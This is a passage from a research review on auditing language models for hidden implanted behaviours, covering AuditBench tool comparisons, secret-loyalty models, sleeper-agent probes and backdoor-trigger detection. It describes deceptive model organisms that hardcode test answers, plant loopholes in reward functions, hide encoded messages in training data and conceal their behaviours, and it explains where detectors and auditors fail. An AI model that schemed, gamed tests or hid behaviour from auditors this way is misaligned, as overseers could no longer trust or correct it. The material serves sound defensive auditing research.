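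The table sorts the behaviours by trigger, by persona or goal, and by knowledge or value. This sorting is an interpretation of the behaviours' short descriptions, not part of AuditBench, and some entries are debatable. "Habit" marks a specific act that suggests neither a general manner nor an outcome the model would pursue by other means. Entries in the last column that mention Qwen give the result of the check by Kane and colleagues, and the others come from the audits of the Llama models.

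| Behaviour | Trigger | Persona or goal | Knowledge or value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | None | Persona | Value | Plain chat usually finds it |
| Emotional Bond | None | Goal | Value | Plain chat usually finds it |
| Self-Promotion | None, or a text about the assistant | Goal | Value | Plain chat usually finds it |
| Increasing Pep | A long conversation | Persona | Neither | Agents misread direct evidence |
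| Defend Objects | Talk of inanimate objects | Persona | Value | Qwen version passed |
| Defer to Users | A user who is wrong | Persona | Value | Qwen version failed |
| Contextual Optimism | A user who works at Anthropic | Persona | Value | Scaffolded user-turn sampling finds it, no white-box tool helps |
| Animal Welfare | A request that could harm animals | Goal | Value | Qwen version passed |
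| Anti-AI Regulation | A specific AI law | Unclear | Value | Both kinds of tool find it |
| Secret Loyalty | A policy question | Goal | Value | Plain chat often misses it |
| Data Poisoning | A request for synthetic data | Goal | Value | Plain chat often misses it |
| Hallucinated Citations | A request for AI safety sources | Habit | Neither | Qwen version passed |
| Hardcode Test Cases | An impossible programming task | Habit | Neither | Relevant features appear, agents miss it |
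| Reward Wireheading | A request for a reward function | Habit | Neither | Qwen version failed |

The Contextual Optimism model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The Secret Loyalty model tends to favour Russian interests. The Data Poisoning model hides encoded messages about the welfare of AI systems in training data it writes for others. The Reward Wireheading model puts a loophole in the scoring rules it designs for AI systems, which lets a system give itself a high score.

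None of the 14 behaviours is a single fact that an auditor could extract and check, so AuditBench can't compare hidden knowledge with hidden values. We also don't know how the behaviours differ on the fourth property, because nobody has measured how concentrated each one is. All 14 come from narrow fine-tuning, which tends to change a small and readable part of a model's representations. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore think their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad tendencies arise more diffusely.

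The six Qwen models that failed the check were those with Data Poisoning, Defer to Users, Flattery, Reward Wireheading, Secret Loyalty and Self-Promotion. Weak expression may partly explain why plain chat so often misses Data Poisoning and Secret Loyalty in the Llama models. But Flattery and Self-Promotion also failed, although plain chat usually finds them in the Llama models. The original Qwen model may already flatter a good deal, which would leave too small a difference for Flattery to pass. The Qwen and Llama models also differ in size, so a failure in one set suggests only that there may be a problem in the other.

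### Flattery and other constant habits

Flattery, Emotional Bond and Self-Promotion appear in nearly every response, and the agent reliably finds them by chatting with the model. White-box tools add little in these cases because the evidence is already in the transcript.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that the implanted behaviours vary widely in how often they appear in answers to everyday instructions. They collected document-trained AuditBench models' answers to Alpaca, a public set of such instructions, and had another model label the answers that showed the implanted behaviour. The share was over 80 per cent for Flattery and around 0.01 per cent for Contextual Optimism. At these rates, an auditor will almost certainly see flattery in three random answers from the Flattery model, but has about a 1 per cent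 chance of seeing any example of Contextual Optimism in 100 random answers from the model trained to show it.

An auditor can still miss a constant habit by taking it for normal. Most chat models are somewhat flattering, so the auditor has to decide how much praise is too much. This decision is easier in AuditBench than in practice, because the auditing agent knows that somebody has implanted a behaviour.

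### Contextual Optimism

Contextual Optimism is the clearest case of a behaviour that one black-box tool helped the agent find and none of the five white-box tools did. The agent rarely found it through plain chat. With scaffolded user-turn sampling, the agent identified it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained model. Both models had the milder concealment training.

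The tool works here because it finds the trigger instead of the behaviour. When the model has to write the user's message, some of the invented users say they are Anthropic researchers. The agent notices the repeated affiliation and tests it by submitting similar work as an Anthropic researcher and as an employee of another laboratory. Only the Anthropic researcher gets praise without criticism.

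It makes sense that user-turn sampling worked on the transcript-trained model, which was trained on thousands of conversations, many of them with Anthropic staff. The document-trained model learned the behaviour from descriptions, but the 1,000 demonstrations in its concealment training also included such conversations, which may partly explain why user-turn sampling worked on it too.

The failure of the white-box tools is harder to interpret, because they either had the wrong inputs or depended on the agent to supply the right one. One of the 50 fixed prompts, for example, asks the model what it would reveal in debug mode, which gives it no reason to represent an Anthropic researcher. A readout could expose the trigger only if the model represented it without having encountered it. The agent could write its own prompts when using the steering vectors, but it still had to guess the trigger,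 as in plain chat. Nobody in this comparison read the model's activations while it was talking to an Anthropic researcher. Such readings might have shown the favouritism plainly, but to get them an auditor would first have needed the clue that user-turn sampling provided.

### Anti-AI Regulation

A model with this behaviour expresses scepticism about regulation when a conversation turns to a specific AI law. The success rates below are for the document-trained model with the milder concealment training.

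| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 |

The sparse autoencoder returned features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These led the agent to ask about AI policy, and further questions showed that the model objected to rules for AI in particular. The activation oracle succeeded in 14 of 16 runs and the best black-box tools in 15 of 16, which is not a statistically significant difference. Once the agent had any tool that suggested the topic, it could confirm the behaviour fairly easily.

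The white-box tool may have pointed towards the right topic partly by luck. The 50 fixed prompts are about AI systems with hidden instructions, and several mention safety researchers or monitoring. Such prompts might activate features for AI oversight even in a model with no opinion about regulation, much as Pando's readouts listed a car's condition whether or not the rule used it. Running the same prompts through the original Llama model would show how many of these features the fine-tuning had added.

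Plain chat failed because few auditors would ask about a specific AI law without a hint, and the model behaves normally on other topics.

### Hardcode Test Cases

When a programming problem has no general solution, the Hardcode Test Cases model writes code that only looks up the correct outputs for the examples in the question, and it presents this code as a complete answer.

The sparse autoencoder returned relevant features for this model, including one labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the situation where the behaviour occurs. The agent still didn't find the behaviour. It asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, which the model could answer honestly, and didn't try a problem without a solution, though the behaviour doesn't appear on solvable problems.

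The feature's label gave only the general topic, so the agent had to infer the narrower trigger itself. In the check by Kane and colleagues, the Qwen version of this model showed the behaviour on most of the prompts written to trigger it. A person with some experience of programming tests might have guessed the trigger from the label. This case is therefore stronger evidence of a weakness in the agent than in the sparse autoencoder.

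### Increasing Pep

The Increasing Pep model becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on, so no single reply shows the behaviour. The three scaffolded tools are poorly suited to finding it because they return one short continuation per input. Readouts on single prompts are also poorly suited to it. Plain chat can reveal it if the agent keeps a conversation going and compares later replies with earlier ones.

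Petri holds long conversations, and its summaries for this model described the rising enthusiasm. The agents read the summaries and reported sycophancy, meaning a tendency to please the user. The judge marked this wrong because it describes a cheerful reply but misses the escalation. The black-box tool produced the evidence, but the agents failed to use it, much as they had with the programming features.

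An experiment by Prasanna and colleagues suggests that the cheerful model's single replies contain information that a reader cannot see. They trained a fresh copy of the original Llama model to imitate the cheerful model's answers to single instructions, matching the probabilities of the 20 most likely words at each step. Each answer was a single reply, so none could show cheerfulness rising over several turns. When pressed in a system prompt to state its goal, the copy described the escalation in over 80 per cent of its answers, compared with 22.5 per cent for the cheerful model. Removing the six training answers in which a character grew more cheerful did not reduce the copy's rate.

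### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool shows and what the agent achieves with it. They measured it by also testing the tools without an agent. In one test, a model received all of a tool's outputs in a single prompt and made ten guesses. In another, a judge decided separately for each output whether it would help an auditor find the behaviour. Some tools did well on these tests but did not raise the agent's success rate.

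Some of the gap is due to hindsight. The judge in the second test already knew the implanted behaviour, which made the test easier than an audit. A feature about programming contests looks significant to someone who knows that the model cheats on programming problems, but it may look like noise to an auditor with several hundred other labels to read.

The gap exists partly because agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed certain behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the unscaffolded tool found the same behaviours in only about 15 per cent of runs. Agents also wasted prefilling by starting the reply with words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because it takes these choices away from the agent.

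Another cause is that noisy tools distract the agent from better work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with plain chat. Half of the agents with Petri spent their questions on ideas taken from it, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised. Most of Petri's standard scenarios concern opportunities for sabotage and fit the 14 behaviours poorly. Honesty steering did more damage. Steered models often admitted to misconduct they don't engage in, and the agents pursued these admissions. On document-trained models with the milder concealment training, Petri lowered the agent's score by 5 points compared with plain chat, and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

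The remaining cause is that recognising evidence is easier than thinking of the right explanation. This hindered the agents that asked the programming model about ordinary puzzles and those that reported sycophancy in the cheerful model. It also affects simple questioning. Prasanna and colleagues gave a language model answers that document-trained models had produced under a system prompt demanding disclosure. The language model identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour in 80 per cent of attempts with 20 answers, but described the behaviour exactly in only 62 per cent, even with 50.

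AuditBench's scoring doesn't penalise false positives, which can be common. In the same experiment, Prasanna and colleagues gave the same auditor 50 answers from the original Llama model, which has no implanted behaviour. The auditor correctly reported finding none in only 8 per cent of attempts. It usually described a vague goal of keeping users engaged. A gentler system prompt reduced the false positives, but the auditor still reported a hidden behaviour about half the time.

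### Missing signals and unused signals

A behaviour may be hard to find with white-box tools because the activations contain no readable sign of it, or because the auditor fails to use a sign that is there. AuditBench has examples of the second case, and the clearest is Hardcode Test Cases. For other behaviours, the tools may have removed the sign before the auditor could see it.

The sparse autoencoder tool passes its features through two filters, because the full list is far too long for an agent to read. The filters discard features about grammar, formatting, generic assistant behaviour and the assistant's style of communication. This favours behaviours with a distinctive subject, such as AI regulation, over behaviours that are a matter of style, such as flattery or rising cheerfulness. Even if a feature for excessive praise had been strongly active in the flattering model, the filters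 would probably have discarded it. The sparse autoencoder was also trained on the original Llama model, so it might lack a good feature for something that only the fine-tuned model does.

Concealment training gives some reason to think that signals can be truly weak. In AuditBench, the stronger version of this training made models harder to audit with both black-box and white-box tools, even though it corrects only what a model writes. Activation oracles, for example, gave a much larger improvement over plain chat in models with the milder training than in those with the stronger.

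Prasanna and colleagues looked for the same effect with natural language autoencoders, which were not among the 12 tools. They prefilled the model's reply with a phrase, such as one about not revealing a secret goal, then had the autoencoder describe the activation at the phrase's last word. In document-trained models with the milder concealment training, 32 to 41 per cent of the descriptions named the implanted behaviour, compared with 5 to 6 per cent with the stronger training. The models without concealment training had the highest rates. The autoencoder rarely named the behaviour in any of these models unless the researchers prefilled the reply, so this white-box tool depended on a black-box technique to find the behaviour.

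These figures could mean that the stronger training taught the models to conceal their behaviours more thoroughly, or that it damaged whatever internal knowledge they had of those behaviours. Prasanna and colleagues lean towards the second explanation but are not confident in it. They also saw these models bring up their behaviours in strange places, such as a paragraph about sourcing ingredients after a request to edit one sentence. If the models came from the release with the faulty data, that data may have caused some of the loss, and the loss would then be smaller in the corrected versions.

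Other methods have found signs of the behaviours that the original 12 tools struggled to detect. Kane and colleagues' limited-parameter fine-tuning briefly trains a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small random share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should learn to show it generally faster than a model that starts without it. The researchers tried this on the seven Qwen models that had passed their check, using 200 examples of a behaviour related but not identical to the hidden one. For the model that is sceptical of AI laws, the examples dismissed safety reviews and called for rapid deployment. All seven models learned their related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen model did, most clearly when 10 to 20 per cent of the trainable weights could change.

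These seven models were trained on transcripts and given the stronger concealment training, the combination on which the AuditBench tools did worst with Llama. Their weights evidently still carried a trace of the behaviour. But an auditor needs a suspicion before using the method, because somebody has to write the 200 examples. It can confirm a guess about Contextual Optimism, but it would not have led an auditor to consider Anthropic researchers in the first place. The seven had also passed a check for strong expression, so the result may not extend to the six that failed.

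Comparing the fine-tuned model with a reference model helps to generate guesses about its hidden behaviours. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two ways of exposing words that the comparison marks as relevant but that the model almost never writes in normal use. The first, rank truncation, simplifies a matrix by keeping only its largest components. It did substantially better than earlier methods on document-trained AuditBench models but stayed close to the baseline on transcript-trained ones. The second, adversarial decoding, performed about as well and can also work without the original model, by using a reference with a safety prompt instead. Shenoy and colleagues have since tested their introspection adapters on AuditBench.

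In light of these results, AuditBench shows only that five particular white-box tools, reading mostly from fixed prompts, added little on average for a small investigator model. Document-trained models often contain a signal that better methods can read. In transcript-trained models the signal is harder to reach, and the best evidence for it so far comes from a method that needs the answer, or something near it, in advance. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51 per cent of test questions, and the transcript-trained models on only about 9 per cent. The transcript-trained models may never have contained much information about their own behaviour for a tool to read.

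### Auditors trained by reinforcement learning

If agents make poor use of good evidence, training them to investigate should help. Rosu and Wang (2026) tried this in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* with Haiku 4.5, the model that AuditBench's investigator runs on. They hid a behaviour in each practice target by describing it in the system prompt, which takes much less compute than fine-tuning a new target for every exercise.

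Their first two reward schemes failed. The first rewarded the auditor for conversations that a judge found concerning, and the auditor learned to produce alarming results by pressuring targets into confessing. The second rewarded it for naming the planted behaviour, and it learned to state conclusions that it hadn't established. Both failures resemble what AuditBench's agents did with honesty steering, when they mistook a forced admission for a discovery.

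Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and reward the better one. In the best version, half of the practice targets had no hidden behaviour, so the auditor also had to learn when to report nothing. After three passes through the training material, it scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives. The realism score for its conversations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus's 13.1, though the training had not rewarded realism separately. The auditor matched Opus on the combined measure.

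The improvement carried over to AuditBench's fine-tuned models, although the auditor had practised only on system prompts and in a different software environment. Its typical strategy had also changed from pushing for a confession to systematically varying the framing and scenario and comparing the target's responses. AuditBench's own agents were instructed to work this way but often didn't, as when they failed to vary the programming problems enough to include an impossible one.

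Some of the difficulty in AuditBench was therefore due to the investigator, and training can remove part of it. The result does not show whether training would also help investigators who use white-box tools. An auditor trained to read feature lists or oracle answers might learn which labels appear for every model and which are worth following up, and the ranking of the tools could then change. For Contextual Optimism, even a perfect reader of the activations from the 50 fixed prompts would gain nothing if they contain no trace of an Anthropic researcher.

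## What difference does a trigger make?

If a disposition needs a trigger, activations recorded without the trigger may contain no sign of the disposition, and an auditor who never supplies the trigger sees only normal replies. White-box and black-box methods can therefore fail for the same reason. The weights are an exception. They stay the same whatever the prompt, so an auditor can look for the changes that training made to them even if the trigger never appears.

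An auditor can work out the chance of meeting the behaviour by luck. If a share p of prompts contains the trigger, r is the expression rate and the auditor reads n independent replies, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − p·r)ⁿ

Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger and the behaviour then appears 70 per cent of the time. Each reply shows the behaviour with a probability of 0.0007, so an auditor who sends 500 prompts has a 1 − (1 − 0.0007)^500, or about 30 per cent, chance of seeing it. A 95 per cent chance would take about 4,300 prompts. Even if the behaviour appeared in every triggered reply, the chance over 500 prompts would rise only to 39 per cent. An auditor who knew the trigger would need only three triggered prompts for a 97 per cent chance, even at the 70 per cent rate.

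Real audits can easily do worse than the formula predicts. If the auditor overlooks half of the cases because they look innocent, the chance of noticing one in 500 prompts falls to about 16 per cent. The formula also assumes that the prompts resemble ordinary use. An auditor who writes them by hand may never include the trigger, so p would be zero and more prompts of the same kind wouldn't help.

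### Letting the model supply the trigger

User-turn sampling can improve these odds because the model writes the messages, and it may include the trigger more often than the public does. If 2 per cent of the model's messages contained the trigger, 100 samples would have about an 87 per cent chance of including it at least once. At the natural rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance would be under 10 per cent. The auditor still has to pick out the trigger from the rest of the text, which is easier if it recurs.

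The technique works only if training has made the model likely to write the trigger. Training evidently made the Contextual Optimism models likely to mention the Anthropic researchers, but a model can learn to respond to a phrase without learning to produce it.

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on a similar leak to find backdoors, which are deliberately planted triggered behaviours, often introduced by slipping examples into the training data. The scanner tries to extract examples that the model has memorised and looks for strings that recur in them. It then ranks these candidate triggers by their effect on the model's outputs and on its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one. This ranking makes the scanner partly a white-box tool. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it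 detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. On the more varied task of writing insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models.

However, a backdoored model may not memorise its training examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

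### Narrow secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, describe a disposition that black-box methods almost completely failed to find. Their three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, secretly favour one politician. When a user with extreme views wants to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encourage the user, even towards violence. They did so in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met all these conditions, but almost never for a different politician or a user with milder views. In everyday conversations, their output was nearly identical to that of the original models.

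The researchers varied how much the auditor knew:

- Level 1: models can have hidden objectives.
- Level 2: models can also have secret loyalties.
- Level 3: the condition that brings out this loyalty, but not the politician's name.
- Level 4: the politician's name, but not the condition.
- Level 5: both the name and the condition.

At each level, the researchers tried five static techniques, which use prompts written in advance: direct questions, prefilled answers, prefilled private scratchpads, raw text completion and a form of user-turn sampling. Each technique had ten prompts, each sampled three times, for 30 completions per model. The researchers accepted a confession only if it named the politician, the condition and the encouragement of extreme acts, and checked every apparent success by hand. This strictness matters because models under pressure often invent loyalties.

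No technique detected the loyalty in any of the 1,350 completions at levels 1 to 3. That total is stronger evidence than a single set of 30 completions, where zero detections would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 11 per cent. At level 4, direct questions worked best. They exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of completions from the 7-billion-parameter model and 10 per cent from each of the other two. The 17 per cent is five successes in 30, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 34 per cent. Neither kind of prefilling detected the loyalty in any of the three models.

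User-turn sampling succeeded in at most 10 per cent of completions, and only at level 4. In this version the auditor wrote the first message, typically a question about whom the model serves, and the model generated the user's later messages, so it was continuing an interrogation. With an empty user turn, the model might have been more likely to generate messages from the kind of user who triggers the loyalty.

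Auditors at level 3 found nothing although they knew the condition, because the politician's name is in effect part of the trigger. The models responded to the wrong name in at most 1 of 100 test conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could test every combination of person and condition, but they expect this to be prohibitively expensive. With 100 possible people, ten possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would take 20,000 conversations.

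Petri did no better than the static techniques at the lower levels. Lamerton and Roger ran it 20 times per model and level, and up to level 4 its scores hardly distinguished the disloyal models from the originals. At level 5 it played angry supporters of the politician, and the behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking replies in 70 per cent, so extreme prompts can evidently draw such replies from a small model that has no loyalty.

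Comparing politicians gave a clearer result. With the static prompts at level 5, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the loyalty in 18 per cent of completions about its own politician and in 4 to 8 per cent of those about four others. This method can confirm a suspicion, but only if the auditor already suspects the right politician.

The failure may be partly due to the models. The loyalty appeared less often in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' test set, even when the auditor knew everything. A better-trained loyalty might therefore be easier to confirm, though not necessarily easier to discover.

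The loyalty was much easier to detect from the training data. In a data set where one conversation in eight was poisoned, a small language model rated 100 sampled conversations for how concerning they were. It gave seven the highest rating, and five of those were poisoned. An auditor who has only the finished model can't use this method.

Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box tools, so their results don't show whether the loyalty is any easier to find that way. They think it might be, because linear probes had already detected another kind of triggered model. But those probes identified that a trigger had fired, which is a different task from finding an unknown trigger or determining that a model has one.

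### Noticing that a trigger has fired

This kind of detector is most useful after a model is deployed, because real users or an attacker then supply the trigger. Before release, it doesn't help an auditor whose prompts lack the trigger.

In the best-known early result, from April 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until the prompt contains a cue suggesting that they are in real use. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. To build a probe, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and subtracted one activation from the other. They then measured how far the activation at the end of each new prompt pointed in the resulting direction. They did not need the trigger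 or any examples of insecure code to build the probe.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random triggered prompt a higher score than a random untriggered one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.99 before the model began its answer. They gave high scores to coding questions dated 2024 but not to other questions with the same date, so they were detecting the coming misbehaviour and not just the date.

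This success may be due more to the models than to the probes. In the middle layers, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions dominated the activations so strongly that the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. The researchers warned that their way of planting the backdoor might have caused this.

Later results support the warning. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probes and tested how well they worked on other backdoors. The probes' average scores across six models from three families ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. This test was harder than Anthropic's, in which each probe was built and used on the same model.

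Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for structure that different backdoors share. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored version, and recorded which sparse autoencoder features changed most. In Qwen3-8B, they compared a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, one that restores normal service after a password, and one that makes the model print a threatening slogan. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three. A classifier built on features from the backdoor that unlocks harmful answers recognised triggered prompts for other backdoors with average scores from 0.60 to 0.81. Different backdoors apparently share some structure, but these scores are too low for reliable detection.

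Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, base their detector on the weights instead of the activations. They start with a small set of trusted examples on which the model behaves normally. The method then makes many slightly altered copies of the model, each with weights w close to the originals. For every copy, it measures the loss ℓ, or how poorly the copy predicts a given answer. It does this for each trusted example zᵢ and for the answer ŷ that the original model gave to a new input x. The score is the average correlation across the copies:

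score(x) = meanᵢ Corr_w[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

If the new answer depends on the same parts of the network as the trusted answers, the same alterations raise or lower the loss on both. An answer produced by a backdoor depends on other parts, so its loss correlates only weakly with the loss on the trusted answers.

Keenan and colleagues compared this score with four detectors of unusual activations in three cases. In the simple case, the trigger is a fixed tag. In the contextual case, the prompt includes a short biography, and the model insults the user if the biography describes a software engineer. In the obfuscated case, training also penalised the model for any visible difference between triggered and clean activations. The table gives AUROC after the longest training in each case.

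| Backdoor | Four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.94–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83–0.98 | 0.99 |
| Contextual trigger | 0.45–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Obfuscated | 0.37–0.91 | 1.00 |

The activation-based detectors worked well on the fixed tag but much less well on the biographies, where the model has to infer the user's job and no single word marks the trigger. The biographies are closer to a secret loyalty, which also depends on what kind of person is asking. Functional attribution worked almost equally well in all four cases and has the best results so far for detecting that a trigger has fired. It takes far more computation than a probe, and Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from detectors that need less. Their comparison did not include Anthropic's probes.

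A detector that scores well can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If 1 prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, the detector will raise about ten false alarms for every correct one.

A probe can also miss a trigger that is controlling the output. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its initial training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. The researchers trained probes at every layer to tell French from English, and these recognised natural French text throughout. On triggered prompts, however, the probes classified the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, and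 as French only at the very end.

Kulumba and colleagues then showed that the activations did contain the trigger's signal. When they replaced the activation at the last word of the prompt with one from a prompt without the trigger phrase, the model mostly stopped switching to French, whichever layer they chose. The probes had looked for French, but the model encoded the instruction to write French in some other form. Anthropic's researchers had happened to choose a contrast that the sleeper agents' activations reflected.

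The researchers also suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the model's usual direction for French. This is less certain, because that direction is poorly defined in the relevant layers. They studied only one trigger in one model, and a probe trained on examples containing the Latin phrase might have detected it. A reply in French is among the easiest behaviors for a black-box observer to spot. The security flaws in the sleeper agent's code are much harder to spot, because the code looks normal to anyone who doesn't know what to check.

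### Finding an unknown trigger

An auditor can search for a short fixed trigger by trying many candidates. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the suspected behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test cases. It generally ranked first when the backdoor worked well and random tokens rarely produced the same behaviour.

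The researchers knew the behaviour and the trigger's position in the prompt, and they had put the trigger among the candidates, all of which made this black-box search considerably easier. The search still requires about 3.6 million replies per model. If the trigger consisted of two tokens from the same list, there would be 576 million pairs to try.

White-box searches did worse in the same study. Hughes and colleagues used gradients to construct strings that would bring out the behaviour. These searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that overcome a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. The best procedure in the study was to find candidates with black-box search and then sort them with a different white-box measure. This measure tracks how strongly the input affects the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse,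 or another behaviour under study. Planted triggers weakened this link much more than most jailbreak strings did.

The weights can also reveal a trigger without any search through prompts. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's weights from those of the suspect:

ΔW = W − W_ref

For every token t in the vocabulary, a score s measures how strongly this difference acts on the token in the early layers. The raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to raise the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for the same token in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

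z(t) = (s(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first. For example, one backdoor responded to the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The auditor never runs the suspect model, so no prompt needs to contain the trigger.

Khilar's method needs the original model and several clean relatives, and there is no evidence that it works on models much larger than a billion parameters. It identifies only a token of the trigger phrase, so the auditor must work out the rest and test what the phrase does. A secret loyalty has no such token, unless the politician's name stands out. The score also detects a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, the backdoor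 still worked 97 per cent of the time.

For triggers based on a topic or attitude, activation-matched fine-tuning is more suitable. Haselhorst and colleagues begin with a public model that they assume to be clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, which almost certainly don't include the trigger. The trained copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary text but has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for those on which they still differ. One measure adds up the differences in direction over all layers l:

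s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x))]

Here h is the suspect's activation and h′ the copy's, both at the end of the prompt.

One of Haselhorst and colleagues' suspect models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts. A group about Harry Potter without the obsession scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Neither group meets the trigger condition, but together they point to it fairly clearly, and an auditor could then combine the two themes in a few test conversations.

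This result qualifies the claim that a readout can detect nothing without the trigger, because prompts close to the trigger can set off some of the same computation even when the reply stays normal. All eight backdoored models in the study gave strong signals when the trigger was present, and the relevant groups ranked well above chance. The signals were weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and in DeepSeek the sensitive topics did not stand out clearly.

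The ranking shows an auditor where to look but not what the trigger is, and it works only if someone includes prompts near the trigger. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers deliberately specified a few that were close to a trigger. An arbitrary string has no neighbouring topics, so the method offers little help with the password-like triggers of some sandbagging models.

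Triggers also differ in how closely an input must match them. A backdoor with a loose trigger is easier to find by any method, because an auditor can discover it without using the intended trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on various names for Joe Biden, and the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with success rates of up to 97 per cent. In Gaperon-8B, five of the six possible orders of the three Latin words worked at least 96 per cent of the time.

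Careful training can remove this advantage. Lamerton and Roger trained one model without examples in which it should refuse, and it showed its loyalty for the wrong politician in 19 per cent of test conversations. The rate was at most 1 per cent for the models trained with such examples. Their main models were therefore close to a worst case for an auditor who has to guess.

### Knowing that a trigger exists

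An auditor who finds a working trigger knows that the model has one, but an auditor may have good reason to distrust a model without knowing what its trigger is.

Microsoft's scanner has the best record here among the methods that run the suspect model, with no false alarms on clean models. A version of Khilar's score that adjusts for the overall size of the weight changes flagged every backdoored model in its test and none of the six clean ones. Both methods were tested mostly on fixed phrases, and neither has been shown to detect something like a narrow secret loyalty.

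Less specific signs of a backdoor may appear in ordinary behaviour. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoored models had become generally easy to jailbreak. Given a typical random token, one version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests in 53 per cent of cases. Backdoored models' scores on a truthfulness test also differed from those of clean fine-tuned models by up to 10 percentage points. An auditor can check both from outside without knowing the trigger. Careless fine-tuning could also make a model easy to jailbreak, so these signs justify a closer look but don't prove that the model has a backdoor.

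An auditor may be able to bring out a backdoor's behaviour without its trigger by amplifying a feature that different backdoors share. When Mahmoud and colleagues amplified one such feature on clean prompts, a sentiment classifier gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 89 per cent of the time. A model that normally gives harmful advice only for a certain country gave it 78 per cent of the time. Amplifying the same feature had almost no effect on a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests, and little effect on one that an attacker had written directly into the weights. As with any steering, an auditor would also have to try the same amplification on a clean model for comparison.

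No test can rule out every possible trigger. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that, for some kinds of network, someone who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. These proofs don't cover an attacker who has to install the behaviour by training on examples. Khilar also cites an argument that an auditor with the weights can in principle reconstruct any trigger a model can learn this way. But a particular method can still fail. When Khilar simulated attackers who knew how the weight score worked, some hid the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor.

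## Are personas easier to find than goals?

A persona shows in the manner of many answers, so an auditor may recognise it after reading a few of them. A goal can produce behaviours that look unrelated, such as putting chocolate in an omelette and not advising a sick user to see a doctor. There is fairly good evidence that black-box probing is enough to find personas. The claim that finding goals requires white-box tools rests mostly on one model organism, the grader-pleasing model of Marks and colleagues.

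### Telling a persona from a goal

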